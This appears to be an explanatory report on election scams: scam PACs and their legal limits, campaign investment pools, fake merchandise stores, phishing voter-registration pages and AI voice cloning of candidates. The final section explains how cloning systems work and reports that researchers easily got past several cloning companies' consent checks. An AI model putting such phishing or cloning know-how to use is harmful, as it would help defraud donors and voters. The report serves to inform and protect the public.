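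Daly set up a new firm, Better Mousetrap Digital, in September 2023, around the time of his plea. The Washington news outlet NOTUS reviewed FEC records in autumn 2025 and found that dozens of Republican committees had since paid the firm nearly $18 million for digital fundraising, donor lists and other services. According to NOTUS's *A Fundraiser Convicted of Defrauding ‘Vulnerable’ Victims Is Back*, the committee that supports Republican Senate candidates had paid it more than $5.2 million, and a joint fundraising committee for Trump nearly $3.6 million. The Republican National Committee had paid over $1 million, some of it only weeks earlier, but said it had no ongoing relationship with the firm. Senator Markwayne Mullin's campaign said it had not known about Daly's past and would stop using him.

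NOTUS did not report that the new firm had cheated donors. Daly was asking a court to vacate his conviction, arguing that his former lawyers had given him bad advice. His lawyer pointed to the court's remarks at sentencing that donors had put themselves at risk by contributing, but prosecutors had described the victims as vulnerable people, including elderly veterans and a woman with Alzheimer's.

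Even a genuine campaign can hire someone with a fraud conviction, possibly without knowing it, and this is hard for donors to detect. The 1776 Project PAC told NOTUS that Daly had been "a vendor of a vendor". The FEC's records showed the PAC's payments to his firm, but a donor would have had to look up who owned the firm.

### Why high costs alone are not fraud

One possible remedy is to ban PACs from spending more than, say, half their money on fundraising. North Carolina tried something similar with charities. Its law treated a professional fundraiser's fee as reasonable if it was no more than 20% of the money collected. A fee between 20% and 35% was unreasonable if someone showed that the appeal had not involved spreading information or arguing for a cause. Above 35%, the law presumed the fee was unreasonable unless the fundraiser could justify it. Fundraisers also had to tell potential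 donors what share of their recent collections had reached charities.

In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down both rules, the fee limit and the compulsory disclosure, under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An appeal for money usually also argues for a cause, so limiting the fee limits the speech. The percentage a fundraiser takes is also a poor test of honesty, because a small or unpopular group may have to spend heavily to find supporters, and may choose a costly campaign because it spreads the message. The Court held that forcing people to state facts burdens their speech just as forcing them to state opinions does. The state could instead publish fundraisers' accounts itself and prosecute fraud.

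Fifteen years later, in *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed a fraud case against a fundraiser to go ahead. Illinois had sued Telemarketing Associates, which kept 85% of the money it raised for Vietnam veterans while telling donors otherwise, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The Illinois courts had dismissed the fraud claims because of *Riley* and two earlier decisions. A fee limit restrains every fundraiser in advance, whereas a fraud case targets particular false statements that the state has to prove. The Court also said that charging a high fee, or not volunteering what the fee is, is not fraud by itself.

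The PAC that spends $870,000 of its $1,000,000 on fundraising has probably committed no fraud if its callers say only that it supports candidates who favour veterans, and it spends its $30,000 on such candidates. If they say that 90% of each donation goes to candidates, they are lying about something that matters to the donor, and prosecutors have a case. A claim such as "your gift will help elect her" falls somewhere in between when only 3% of the gift does so.

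Both decisions concerned charities, but the courts protect political speech at least as strongly, so a flat limit on PACs' fundraising costs would probably fail for the same reasons.

A careful scam PAC can therefore operate for years. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer, said in The Week's *The scourge of scam PACs* that authorities had largely believed they couldn't prosecute PACs that don't lie outright or hide where the money went. The same limit may also explain why the court ordered Rogers to repay only $491,299 when one of his PACs alone had raised almost $10 million. Prosecutors could charge him for breaking specific promises, but not for running an expensive operation.

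### What the FEC has asked Congress to change

The FEC has asked Congress to act on scam PACs every year since at least 2016, according to *FEC Continues to Grapple with Scam PACs*, an article from the law firm Wiley. In December 2024, the commissioners unanimously approved 17 recommendations to Congress, Garr (2024) reported in *Commission transmits 2024 legislative recommendations*. Two of these were to prohibit fraudulent PAC practices and to widen the existing ban on fraudulently claiming to act for a campaign. Both ranked below the commission's highest priorities, which included higher pay for commissioners.

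According to Porter's report, the existing campaign finance ban covers people who raise money by posing as a candidate or a party, but not people who pose as another PAC. Someone who collects donations in the name of a well-known independent PAC may therefore break the criminal laws on mail and wire fraud without violating the ban. The FEC enforces the ban, but only when it has enough commissioners to vote.

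Porter, a California Democrat, proposed two bills before she left Congress in January 2025. The Stop Scam PACs Act, which she led with the Texas Republican Dan Crenshaw, would have closed this gap. It would also have removed the need to show that the impersonation damaged the candidate or party. In *Bill introduced to clamp down on “scam PACs” that defraud donors*, the campaign group Issue One welcomed the bill as a "first step".

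Her other bill, the SCAM PAC Act, would have barred a PAC that did not spend most of its money on legitimate purposes from paying businesses with financial or family ties to its operators. It avoided a flat limit on fundraising costs, which would conflict with *Riley*, and it would have covered the scheme Ravel described, in which the treasurer owns the consulting firm. It would have done much less about a PAC like Piaro's veterans' foundation. According to the indictment, $86,000 went to relatives and over $13 million to a telemarketer, but nothing in it suggests that Piaro had a stake in the telemarketer's companies.

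Neither bill became law. Porter's report suggests that some politicians may fear a crackdown would reach tactics their own campaigns use, such as fake donation matches, but it gives no evidence of their motives. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) found few recent major changes to campaign finance law. In May 2026 the House received another bill, H.R. 9049. According to the Congressional Record's *Political Action Committees*, it would require committees that take certain actions on behalf of a candidate or party to file separate reports on contributions that arrive fewer than 20 days before an election. Donors would get more information about late money, but the bill's summary includes no limit on what a committee may pay its own operators.

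## How do campaign investment pools and merchandise scams work?

A campaign investment pool promises victims a profit, and a merchandise scam promises them a hat or T-shirt. Unlike scammers who run a fake PAC, these scammers need an excuse when what they promised doesn't arrive.

### What the pool promises

The FBI says scammers offer a guaranteed return if the candidate wins and a larger share for recruiting others. In 2024 it also said that scammers guarantee the pool will grow. The FBI gave no sample message or typical sum in either year, so the following example is invented. A scammer tells a supporter of a Senate candidate that $500 paid now will become $1,000 if she wins, and more if he signs up his friends.

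Scammers benefit from making the payout depend on a candidate's win. Victims don't expect money before election day, so they have no reason to complain until then. If the candidate loses, they may think they made a bad bet and never report a crime.

The offer also contradicts itself, because a return that depends on an election isn't guaranteed. The FBI's *Investment Fraud* page warns that no investment has a guaranteed return.

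### Why the pool can't pay

If 1,000 people each put in $500 and the scammer promises to double their money, the pool holds $500,000 and owes $1,000,000. The money earns nothing, so even an honest organiser would be $500,000 short.

Each new member brings in $500 but adds $1,000 to what the pool owes, so recruiting widens the gap by $500 per person.

The supply of recruits also runs out quickly. The FBI mentions no quota, but suppose one person starts the pool and every member has to recruit three more. The first round needs 3 people, the fifth needs 243 and the tenth needs 59,049. By then the pool has 88,573 members and is about $44 million short. The eighteenth round would need 387 million new people, more than the US population. Whenever recruiting stops, about two thirds of the members are in the last round and have recruited nobody.

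The organiser may promise only a share of whatever is in the pool, which avoids owing more than the pool holds. If 1,000 members each pay in $500, the pool holds $500,000 and equal shares give everyone their $500 back. If 100 of those members earn a second share by recruiting, there are 1,100 shares worth about $455 each. The recruiters receive about $909 each, and the other 900 members lose about $45 each. The recruiting bonus can only come out of other members' money. This assumes that the organiser pays out at all, whereas a scammer keeps the $500,000.

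### What a real campaign could pay back

A genuine campaign couldn't keep the promise either. It spends donations on things like staff and advertising, and winning a seat brings in no revenue to replace that money.

Some campaigns invest spare cash. According to NOTUS's *How Politicians Living and Dead Play the Stock Market With Campaign Cash*, Representative Chuck Fleischmann reported between $10,000 and $13,000 a month in bank interest over two years, while Representative Bill Foster's campaign gained $16,525 one month and lost $21,356 the next. But supporters have no claim on these gains. The FEC's *Investment income and loss* explains that invested money remains the committee's asset and that the committee must report what it earns.

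Federal law also bars campaigns from spending donations on anyone's personal expenses. Under the FEC's *Personal use* guidance, a campaign can pay investment expenses only if the whole investment and its proceeds go towards the election or another permitted use, such as gifts to charity or transfers to party committees. The FEC also allows "any other lawful purpose" that the law doesn't expressly prohibit, but private profits for donors would be very hard to fit under that heading.

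A campaign can return money in a few situations, such as when it repays a supporter's loan. According to the FEC's *Types of contributions*, such a loan counts as a contribution until the campaign repays it, and it can't take the lender over the legal limit. The FEC's *Contribution limits* lists that limit as $3,500 per election for an individual giving to a candidate in 2025–2026. A $10,000 payment from one person to a pool would therefore be more than a candidate could lawfully keep, even with the primary and general election limits combined.

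A campaign may also have to refund money that donors earmarked for the general election if the candidate loses the primary. Those donors get their money back without profit, whereas the pool's organizers promise to pay if the candidate wins.

### Ponzi schemes, pyramids and election contracts

The pool resembles two older frauds. In a Ponzi scheme, the operator claims to invest people's money but uses it to pay earlier investors. *Ponzi Scheme*, from the SEC, the federal investment regulator, says the scheme needs a constant flow of new money and tends to collapse when new investors become hard to find or many existing ones cash out. In a pyramid scheme, people try to make money solely by recruiting others, according to the SEC's *Pyramid Schemes* (2013).

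A campaign investment pool combines the fake investment of a Ponzi scheme with the recruitment rewards of a pyramid scheme. A Ponzi operator has to pay early investors on time because their satisfaction attracts new ones, whereas the organiser of a campaign pool doesn't have to pay anyone until after the election. This makes the fraud cheaper to run, but the scammer has no satisfied investors to point to.

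Political ties can also help sell an ordinary Ponzi scheme. First Liberty, a Georgia lender led by the Republican activist Brant Frost IV, advertised on conservative radio and promised investors returns of up to 16%. Fortune (2025) reported that about 300 investors lost $140 million, an average of nearly $500,000 each. The SEC has sued Frost, alleging that he took $17 million for himself, his relatives and affiliated companies. Fortune (2026) reported that an Alabama state official and a PAC he controlled were among those who lost money. First Liberty wasn't a campaign pool, since it claimed to make business loans, but the case suggests that even people who work in politics can trust an investment because of who is selling it.

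A victim might also confuse the pool with a lawful product. Exchanges such as Kalshi, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises, sell contracts that pay out on an election result. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the candidate wins. Someone else pays 50 cents for the opposite contract and collects the dollar if she loses. If the imaginary pool had spent its $500,000 on these contracts, it would have $1,000,000 before fees if the candidate won and nothing if she lost.

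"Your money doubles if she wins" could therefore describe a real contract as well as a scam. But the buyer of a real contract knows he may lose everything he put in, and any winnings come from people who bet the other way. None of the money goes to the candidate. A pool that claims both to fund her campaign and to double the investor's money would have to use the same $500 for campaign spending and for repaying the investor.

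### The closest cases

There seems to be no public record of a prosecution for a pool that fits the FBI's description. Such a case may still exist, since prosecutors could charge the scheme as ordinary wire fraud without using the FBI's name for it.

The most similar case to be charged involves "Trump Bucks", which are worthless notes, cheques and cards. In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Two Foreign Nationals Charged With Fraudulently Using The Trump Name*, announced indictments against Goran Spiridonov and Kristina Janeva of North Macedonia. Prosecutors allege that they and others told buyers the products would help fund Trump's re-election campaign. Spiridonov allegedly claimed that anyone who bought a "Patriot Eagle" could exchange it for $10,000 once Trump was re-elected.

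As in the pool the FBI describes, victims thought they were funding a campaign and would be paid if the candidate won. But they bought objects rather than shares in a pool, and prosecutors mention no rewards for recruiting in their announcement. The defendants allegedly took hundreds of thousands of dollars, much of it from older people. Both were still at large in May, and no court has tested the charges yet.

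Two years earlier, the broadcaster RFE/RL had investigated the sellers in this trade. Its reporters got into closed groups on the messaging app Telegram and identified 69 people offering fake Trump cards, at least 45 of whom gave their location as Veles, a city in North Macedonia. The sellers' ads included a deepfake of Trump, but many used photographs of celebrities with the cards pasted in. The cards were described as souvenirs on the payment platform. RFE/RL reported that North Macedonia's prosecutors opened a preliminary investigation in March 2024.

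One buyer was Ann Bratton, an 86-year-old from the Nashville area. She paid about $6,000 for 20 cards, each supposedly loaded with $200,000, and expected to get $4 million. After cash machines rejected the cards, she spent over $30,000 on people who offered to help her cash out. The day before she spoke to RFE/RL, "support" staff told her she would lose everything unless she sent another $400.

A woman in Madison, Georgia, told a similar story to sheriff's deputies in 2026, according to WSB-TV's *‘Trump Bucks?’* She had been buying Trump collectibles as an investment since 2020 and estimated that she had lost $100,000 to $200,000. After four years, she received a document that valued her collection at $24,750,900. When she tried to sell, a man asked for $2,400 to send eight people to her home to appraise the collection. She deposited the cash in a Bitcoin machine at a petrol station and scanned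 a code that directed the payment. The sheriff's office referred her case to the FBI.

Both women ended up paying fees to release money that didn't exist, which is known as advance-fee fraud. A pool's organiser could use the same method if the candidate wins, by announcing that the payout is ready and asking each member to pay a "tax" or "transfer fee" first. Trump's victory in November 2024 should have exposed the promise of a payout on his re-election as false, yet prosecutors warned 18 months later that the scheme might still be running.

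Other scammers use cryptocurrency to attract victims as well as to collect payment. Fortune reported that hackers took over X accounts belonging to Trump's relatives in September 2024 to post a fake crypto announcement. Checking the sender's name wouldn't reveal this kind of fraud because the message comes from a relative's real account.

### Merchandise that never arrives

A merchandise scam is simpler. A supporter sees an advertisement for a campaign T-shirt and follows it to a shop with the candidate's name and logo. She pays $25 by card and gets an order confirmation, but the seller never ships the shirt. It may not exist, since the seller needs only a picture of it.

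A complaint on the BBB website describes how a seller can stall. In September 2025, the buyer ordered a shirt commemorating the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and the shop charged the card immediately. It first promised shipment in three to five days, then in 12 weeks. It later supplied an invalid tracking number and finally claimed the parcel had already arrived. The official store of Kirk's organisation told the buyer that the order had probably gone to an unaffiliated site. This is one person's unverified account, and Kirk wasn't a candidate, but stalling like this would help any dishonest seller because buyers have limited time to dispute a card payment.

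The FBI describes a scam in which merchandise never arrives, but buyers can also be misled when it does. If a campaign sells a shirt for $20, the whole $20 counts as a contribution, even if the shirt cost the campaign $5, according to the FEC's *Committee fundraisers and merchandise sales* (2025). An independent seller can ship an identical shirt and give the candidate nothing, even if the buyer wanted to support the campaign.

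Some fake sales sites exist only to collect card and personal details for buying goods elsewhere or stealing identities, according to *Fake merchandise*, a guide on the consumer site Fraud.org. Checkout works well for this because customers expect a shop to ask for their name, address, phone number and card number. A shop that uses an outside payment company may never see the full card number, but it still learns where the buyer lives and which candidate they support.

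### Lookalike campaign stores in 2026

The internet intelligence company WhoisXML API looked for lookalike campaign stores before the midterms and counted 62,081 web addresses with election-related names registered since September 2025. Eppley (2026) reported in *Donor beware* that the company had confirmed 12 live lookalike stores, including one in the name of Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democratic candidate for governor of Georgia. The Bottoms and Ossoff campaigns both said they were trying to get fake sites taken down.

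The stores sold shirts and yard signs, and let customers add a "donation" of up to $1,000 at checkout. Fox News reported that one store kept taking these payments after the candidate's official ActBlue page had stopped accepting contributions.

Shoppers can't easily tell from a web address whether a campaign store is official. Fox News described a store whose address was the Texas Republican Ken Paxton's name followed by ".us", while the much older site's address ended in ".com". The newer site was 58 days old and sold both pro-Paxton and anti-Paxton merchandise, which an official store would be unlikely to do. Alexandre François, who led the research, said AI makes convincing shops quicker to build.

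Registration records rarely identify the owner. The record for a store in Senator Jon Ossoff's name gave an address in Iceland, as did the records for most of the 88 websites selling Trump cards that RFE/RL examined. Icelandic police told RFE/RL that the company behind those addresses, Withheld For Privacy, had no functioning office or staff there and existed to hide website owners. An Icelandic address is therefore little help in locating a seller, and honest website owners use privacy services too.

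The size of the problem is easy to exaggerate. Eppley reported that about a fifth of the sites appeared fraudulent, which would be over 12,000 if she meant the whole set. But Fox News reported that 13,645 addresses, or 22% of the total, merely read like campaign sites. Many of those may belong to real campaigns, fans or people hoping to resell the name. Eppley's estimate may well be a misreading of that figure. The 12 confirmed stores are much better evidence, though there may be more.

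The study also didn't establish that these stores failed to ship their goods. Eppley reported that one store had roughly 1,500 visits in June. If one visit in 50 led to an order, the store would have had 30 orders that month. François told Fox News that he had found no direct evidence that donors lost money or had their data misused, because only the payment platforms could see that and the study didn't include their data.

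## How does a fake voter registration page steal an identity?

Unlike a fake campaign store, which also takes money, a fake voter registration page takes only information, so the victim has no missing parcel or strange card payment to alert her. She may learn of the theft months later, when a lender writes about a loan she never asked for. By then she is unlikely to connect it with a form she filled in before an election.

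### From the message to the copied form

The FBI describes this scheme in only a few lines, so the following example is invented. A scammer texts 10,000 phone numbers in one state, telling the owners they aren't registered to vote, without knowing whether this is true. Many will ignore the message, but some will worry, especially if the registration deadline is close.

The text contains a link that looks official. People tend to read a web address from the left, but the end of the site's name shows who owns it. The name "vote.ri.gov" belongs to Rhode Island's government, because only government bodies can register names ending in ".gov". The name "vote.ri.gov.example.com" would belong to the owner of example.com, and a phone's narrow screen might cut it off after "gov".

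The page behind the link is easy to make because anyone can copy the seal, wording and layout of a state's public site, with or without AI. The scammer only has to make the form send its answers to him instead of the election office. After the victim presses "submit", the page can show a thank-you message and forward her to the state's real site. A victim who wasn't already registered remains unregistered, and she may not find out until she tries to vote.

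Fake pages often don't last long. The security company Check Point said in *The 2026 U.S. Midterms Have a Cyber Problem* (2026) that it took 12 hours on average to deal with fake sites and impersonations. Check Point sells this service, so the figure may be flattering, but even 12 hours is long enough for most people to read a text and respond.

### Why the questions don't expose a fake

People who register to vote normally have to give their name, home address and birth date, plus a driving licence number or the last four digits of their Social Security number. Election offices use the number to check the applicant's identity. Officials try to match it against the state's driver records or the Social Security database, according to the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *FAQ*. A fake form that asks for these details therefore looks correct, and anyone who had registered before might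 find it odd if they were missing.

A fake form is easier to spot if it asks for more than this. Registration is free, so an election office has no reason to ask for a bank card number. A request for a full Social Security number is a weaker warning sign, because a few states ask for it.

Genuine officials also contact voters unexpectedly to ask for these details. In November 2025 North Carolina's board sent a second round of letters to voters whose records lacked a licence number or the last four Social Security digits. It did so under a legal settlement with the US Justice Department, according to WWAY's *State Board of Elections sends second round of registration repair letters*. In wording almost identical to what a scammer could have used, the North Carolina State Board of Elections (2025) urged recipients to respond "as soon as possible", although the board explained in its FAQ that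 the letter didn't mean their registration was incomplete.

The Rhode Island Department of State said it wrote to all the state's active voters that month as part of routine voter list maintenance. Voters whose details were correct didn't have to do anything. Others could make changes at vote.ri.gov by entering their licence or state ID number, Secretary of State Gregg Amore said in Ocean State Media's *Why Rhode Island Secretary of State Gregg Amore’s office sent every voter a letter*. He said thousands had already done so. A Rhode Islander who later got a fake request to verify her voter information might well have remembered the real letter.

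### What a thief can do with the answers

These details are useful to a thief because companies use them to verify customers' identities. Someone who knows a person's name, address, birth date and last four Social Security digits can't use them to withdraw money directly, but may get past the security questions at a phone company or bank.

Taking out a loan in the victim's name usually requires the full Social Security number. A thief who has only the last four digits may be able to find the rest in data stolen from a company. The last four are also the hardest part of most adults' numbers to guess, because until 2011 the first five digits depended on where and roughly when the government issued the number.

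A scammer who doesn't want to impersonate the victim can sell her details to someone who does. The FBI lists contacting her again as another possible use of those details. A call about "a problem with your registration" is more convincing if the caller already knows her birth date and part of her licence number.

Some openly run websites collect much of the same information. VoteSafe.org, where people can check their registration, belongs to America PAC, Elon Musk's super PAC. Legum (2026) reported in *The hidden dangers of Musk's votesafe.org* that the site collects names, birth dates, home addresses, email addresses and mobile numbers. A new privacy policy of 29 August 2026 lets the PAC share or sell personal information to "business partners". The site checks registrations against a file held by the PAC or its vendors rather than the state's own records, so its answer could be out of date.

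Legum's article is highly critical, but it does not accuse America PAC of posing as a state office. His list of the data the site collects does not include licence or Social Security numbers, which matter most for identity theft. VoteSafe users are more likely to get extra political advertising, calls and texts than to have their identities stolen.

### The incidents of 2026

Election officials warned the public about several suspicious messages in 2026. They did not report in those warnings that anyone had lost personal data, and none of the incidents fully matched the scheme the FBI describes.

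In April the Federal Voting Assistance Program, a Defense Department office that helps military personnel and Americans abroad to vote, warned of phishing emails sent in its name. The emails were disguised as a newsletter and had links meant to collect information or install unauthorised software, according to the office's notice, *Phishing Campaign Impersonating FVAP.gov* (2026). The office addressed the notice to election officials and told recipients to contact their IT helpdesk, which suggests that the targets were election staff rather than voters. The notice did not mention a fake registration form or a successful theft.

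The closest match to the scam the FBI describes is an email that the Rhode Island Department of State (2026) warned about on 24 July. Its subject line was "2026 Vote RI Gov Information Verification", and it asked voters to click a link to confirm or update their details, whereas the FBI's scammers tell people that they aren't registered. The state called the email a phishing attempt but reported no victims and didn't describe the page behind the link.

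The sender's address appeared as "admin@vote.sos.ri.gov", which the state had not authorised. The domain was genuine, and two weeks earlier the Rhode Island Department of State had directed readers to vote.sos.ri.gov for election information. Email software can display a false sender, so a voter who compared the address with the state's website could have found a match and trusted the email.

Rhode Island issued another warning in September about a text that asked people to confirm their identity for registration records. News Radio 920's *RI Department Of State Warns Voters About Suspicious Registration Text* (2026) reported only that the state had not sent or authorised the text, and mentioned no theft. The sender may have been a scammer or a private group trying to register voters.

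*County Clerk reports Phishing Scheme* (Foster, 2026) describes another phishing warning, in which the clerk of Kankakee County, Illinois, told people in August not to open an email that imitated a familiar sender. County clerks have many duties besides elections, so the warning is poor evidence of registration fraud.

Identity theft is hard to trace to its source, and a victim may never realise that a registration page was fake. People may therefore have lost data even though no thefts were reported. The public record from 2026 contains evidence of attempted phishing, but not enough to estimate how many identities criminals stole.

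### Why a new web address isn't proof of fraud

Check Point also counted newly registered web addresses, or domains, that contained the words "election" or "vote". It looked at two periods of about a month each:

| Word in the address | January 2026 | 13 April to 14 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "election" | About 1,300 | About 1,140 |
| "vote" | About 2,957 | About 4,010 |

The number of "vote" addresses rose by about 36%, while the number of "election" addresses fell by 12%. An increase is normal as an election approaches, because candidates, local news sites and voter groups need websites. A search for these strings may also catch words like "selection" and "devote", unless the company filtered them out.

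Check Point acknowledged that the number of domain registrations doesn't establish malicious intent. As a comparison, it said it had flagged one in ten new tax-related domains as malicious or suspicious during the 2026 tax season. At that rate, about 515 of the roughly 5,150 addresses from the spring would be malicious or suspicious, but nobody has shown that the tax figure applies to elections.

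The press sometimes described election-themed domains as malicious. TechRadar's *Over 5,000 malicious domains targeting 2026 US Midterm elections spotted going live* (2026) called all the domains malicious in its headline, but the article described them as "election-themed".

The count can also miss real scams. A fake registration page might have an address without either word, or sit on a legitimate business's hacked website. A scammer can send an email that displays a government address, as in Rhode Island, without registering anything.

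Kathy Boockvar, who used to run Pennsylvania's elections, found the growth in election-related websites concerning but feared that the report might frighten people, according to *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (Landers, 2026). Oregon's secretary of state, Tobias Read, called the finding "certainly something to watch" and said it might not be nefarious.

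### Stolen logins for donation sites

In May 2026, Check Point searched criminal markets and found about 9,500 leaked logins for the Democratic donation platform ActBlue and 6,500 for the Republican platform WinRed. Landers gave the ActBlue figure as about 9,600. Check Point found few leaked logins for individual campaign websites in a sample of swing states.

Check Point told Landers that the ActBlue and WinRed logins came from infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and other login data saved in a person's browser. Nobody had to break into either platform to get them. One infected laptop can expose its owner's donation, email and shopping accounts. PBS, which published Landers's article, and Nextgov, which published *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says* (2026), later updated their stories to make the source of the logins clearer.

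A thief who gets into a donor's account may be able to make donations with her saved card. The money would go to a political committee, so this would benefit him only if he controlled the committee or was testing whether the card worked. He might also learn which candidates she supports, which would help him write a convincing appeal. Check Point named donor fraud as a risk, but a leaked login isn't evidence that anyone has used it, and some of the passwords may be old.

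An infostealer can take these logins without the victim typing anything into a fake site, so they are a separate problem from fake registration pages. A phishing email like the ones sent in the Federal Voting Assistance Program's name can lead to either problem, since its link can open a false page or a malicious download.

### How lawful mailings cause false alarms

Many alarming messages about registration come from groups that really are trying to register people. In 2024, a political consulting firm sent the texts that most resembled the scheme the FBI describes. The texts claimed that the recipient wasn't registered and linked to an obscure website.

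Most of the complaints in 2026 were about letters. In June, the Voter Participation Center and its sister group, the Center for Voter Information, announced that they would mail more than 4.7 million registration applications, including about 204,000 to Ohio. County election boards in Ohio got many calls, and some residents worried that their registration had disappeared, according to Hoodline's *Official-Looking Election Mail Has Ohio Voters Flooding County Hotlines* (2026), an AI-assisted article based partly on the *Cincinnati Enquirer*'s reporting. Madison County officials said the letters weren't "nefarious" and that people could use the enclosed forms to register.

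These groups often rely on commercial data, which can be wrong about who lives at an address and whether they are registered. If 1% of the 4.7 million applications went to people who had already registered, 47,000 people would be needlessly alarmed. A Florida elections official told WUSF (2026) that letters arrive addressed to pets and children, and that his office gets complaints every year because the mail looks official.

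Another group, Ready to Register, made more serious mistakes. In the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Bulk Voter Registration Mailings Cause Voter Confusion, Additional Work for Counties* (2026), officials listed these problems:

- The application form was out of date and included four parties that the state no longer recognised.
- Some letters were addressed to dead people.
- Letters to voters in New Hanover County gave the wrong return address for the county elections board.
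- QR codes on the letters reportedly opened forms already filled in with other people's information.

The last two could expose personal data even though nobody was trying to steal it. A completed application contains much of what an identity thief wants, and it might reach a stranger if it is sent to the wrong address. Legum reported that Ready to Register's website also runs on VoteSafe, so anyone who used the site could be giving information to America PAC as well.

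A week later Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, criticised both Ready to Register and the Center for Voter Information. He had already complained that the Center's letters imitated government documents, according to The VW Independent's *Unsolicited mailings come under scrutiny* (2026). In Georgia a dead dog received one of the mailings from outside groups. Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger opened an investigation into whether they broke state law, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Deceased Georgians Targeted by Voter Registration Mailers; Raffensperger Orders Investigation* (2026). It is therefore too early to call all of these mailings lawful, but careless data explains the letter to the dog better than identity theft does.

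Voters can't simply throw away all official-looking mail from outside groups, either. DeKalb County (2026), also in Georgia, told residents that some of the letters might contain the state's genuine application form. Milwaukee officials gave a similar warning in September about wrong details in outside groups' mail (Johnson, 2026, *Milwaukee voter advocate and election officials warn third-party registration mailers may be incorrect*).

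Official mail can be just as confusing. About 150,000 Arizona voters got a letter from their county's election officials asking "HAVE YOU MOVED?" One recipient, Kimberly Dorris, had not moved, according to Votebeat's *‘HAVE YOU MOVED?’ 150,000 voters receive confusing letter from Arizona election officials* (2026).

False alarms like these make reports of suspicious messages a poor measure of fraud. They may also help scammers, because voters get used to strangers asking about their registration.

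### The polling-place texts in Fulton County

On Election Day, 3 November, voters in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, reported texts saying that their polling places had changed. The county said it hadn't sent them (Charles, 2026, *Here We Go Again*). Raffensperger said that "a few voters" had told officials about misleading texts that day, according to 95.5 WSB's *Brad Raffensperger warns about misleading text messages targeting voters* (2026). The station didn't mention any request for personal information.

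These texts threatened people's votes, not their identities. A voter who believed one and drove across the county shortly before the polls closed might not have had time to get back. Checking for a fake web address wouldn't have protected her, because she wouldn't have had to click a link or fill in a form. She would have needed to look up her polling place on the state's website.

It isn't clear who sent the texts or how many people received them. A group with an old list of polling places could have sent them by mistake. If the sender knew the texts were false and wanted to stop people voting, the texts would fall under one of the election crimes the FBI described in its companion alert, rather than the registration scheme in its scam alert.

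## How is a candidate's voice cloned, and can anyone tell?

Scammers could use the realistic AI voices that the FBI warned about to ask for donations in phone calls or voice messages. Cloning a voice now takes a few seconds of audio and a cheap online service. In experiments, many listeners couldn't tell clones from real voices. Detection software does well in laboratory tests but often does much worse on real-world recordings.

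### How software copies a voice

Developers first train a model on recordings of many speakers. BASE TTS, a 2024 system, learned from more than 100,000 hours of speech, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026). A model learns from these recordings what speakers have in common, such as how spelling relates to sound, how one sound runs into the next and where people pause. It can then imitate a particular person without hearing them say every word, or even every sound.

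To produce speech in one person's voice, a typical cloning system then works like this:

1. A program called a speaker encoder converts a short recording of the person into a set of numbers that represents their voice.
2. The user supplies the text.
3. The model combines the text and the numbers into a detailed plan of the sound, for example how strong each frequency should be from moment to moment.
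4. A decoder, often called a vocoder, turns the plan into sound.

Voice-cloning systems already model speech in general, so a short recording is enough to show how a particular voice differs from others. Early systems instead joined recorded fragments of one person's speech, so each new voice required a large new collection of recordings.

Clones still have flaws. Sun and colleagues explain that models tend to drift towards the average speaker, so a clone can sound human but lack the person's quirks. A model may also get a speaker's accent right in common words but lose it in rare ones. A clone of a candidate might therefore mispronounce the name of a small town in the district, though only a listener who knew how the candidate says it would notice.

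### Recorded messages and live calls

The steps above describe text-to-speech, in which the user types the words. It suits a recorded message that goes out to thousands of people.

In voice conversion, someone speaks the words instead. The software separates what the person says from how their voice sounds, then rebuilds the speech in the target's voice. Brookman (2025), head of technology policy at the product-testing non-profit Consumer Reports, told a Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that the latest models can swap voices in real time. A scammer can therefore answer a donor's questions during a live call.

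Voice conversion software copies tone more reliably than accent, according to Sun and colleagues. A scammer's own accent may therefore still reveal the fake if it differs from the candidate's.

A caller who answers questions may still be AI. A chatbot can write the replies and text-to-speech software can read them out. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) mentions ViKing, a research system that does this with a language model, synthetic speech and a phone connection.

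### Why candidates are easy to clone

Candidates' speeches, debates, interviews and advertisements provide hours of audio, while a scammer who wants to imitate someone's grandson may have only a few seconds from a social media video. A cloning system doesn't need hours of audio, but Sun and colleagues note that the quality of a clone depends on the sample. With more recordings to choose from, a scammer can pick a passage with no applause or music, in which the candidate speaks in the mood the scammer wants to imitate.

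Public recordings can be enough to clone a voice. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 100 American public figures from interviews and podcasts on YouTube. Cloning can also be cheap. The man who cloned President Biden's voice for a robocall in 2024 earned $150 for it and used a service that cost as little as $5 a month, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025).

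Familiarity might protect the best-known politicians, since people recognise voices they know much better than voices they don't. But fame doesn't guarantee that a listener knows the voice. Tang and Groh asked listeners to pick the speaker from four names or answer "I don't know". They chose correctly in about 22% of trials, even though every speaker was a celebrity. Most voters have probably heard much less of their House candidate than of a film star. A scammer who phones them may not need a clone, because they have nothing to compare his voice with.

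### What cloning companies check

A cloning company could make this harder by checking that the speaker has agreed. In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of six companies that offered cloning free or at low cost: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio.

Brookman reported that they succeeded easily with four of the six. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only asked users to tick a box, or make a similar statement, confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made customers speak a specific phrase first. Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify let customers open an account with only a name, an email address or both.

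The "four of six" figure may understate the problem. NBC Miami reported that Resemble AI required a live recording rather than an uploaded file, but the researchers got round this by playing a recording from a computer. Only Descript's safeguard held up reasonably well, because a stranger would have to fake a spoken statement of consent. A stranger could do that with a voice clone from another company, so Descript's safeguard partly depends on its competitors having safeguards too.

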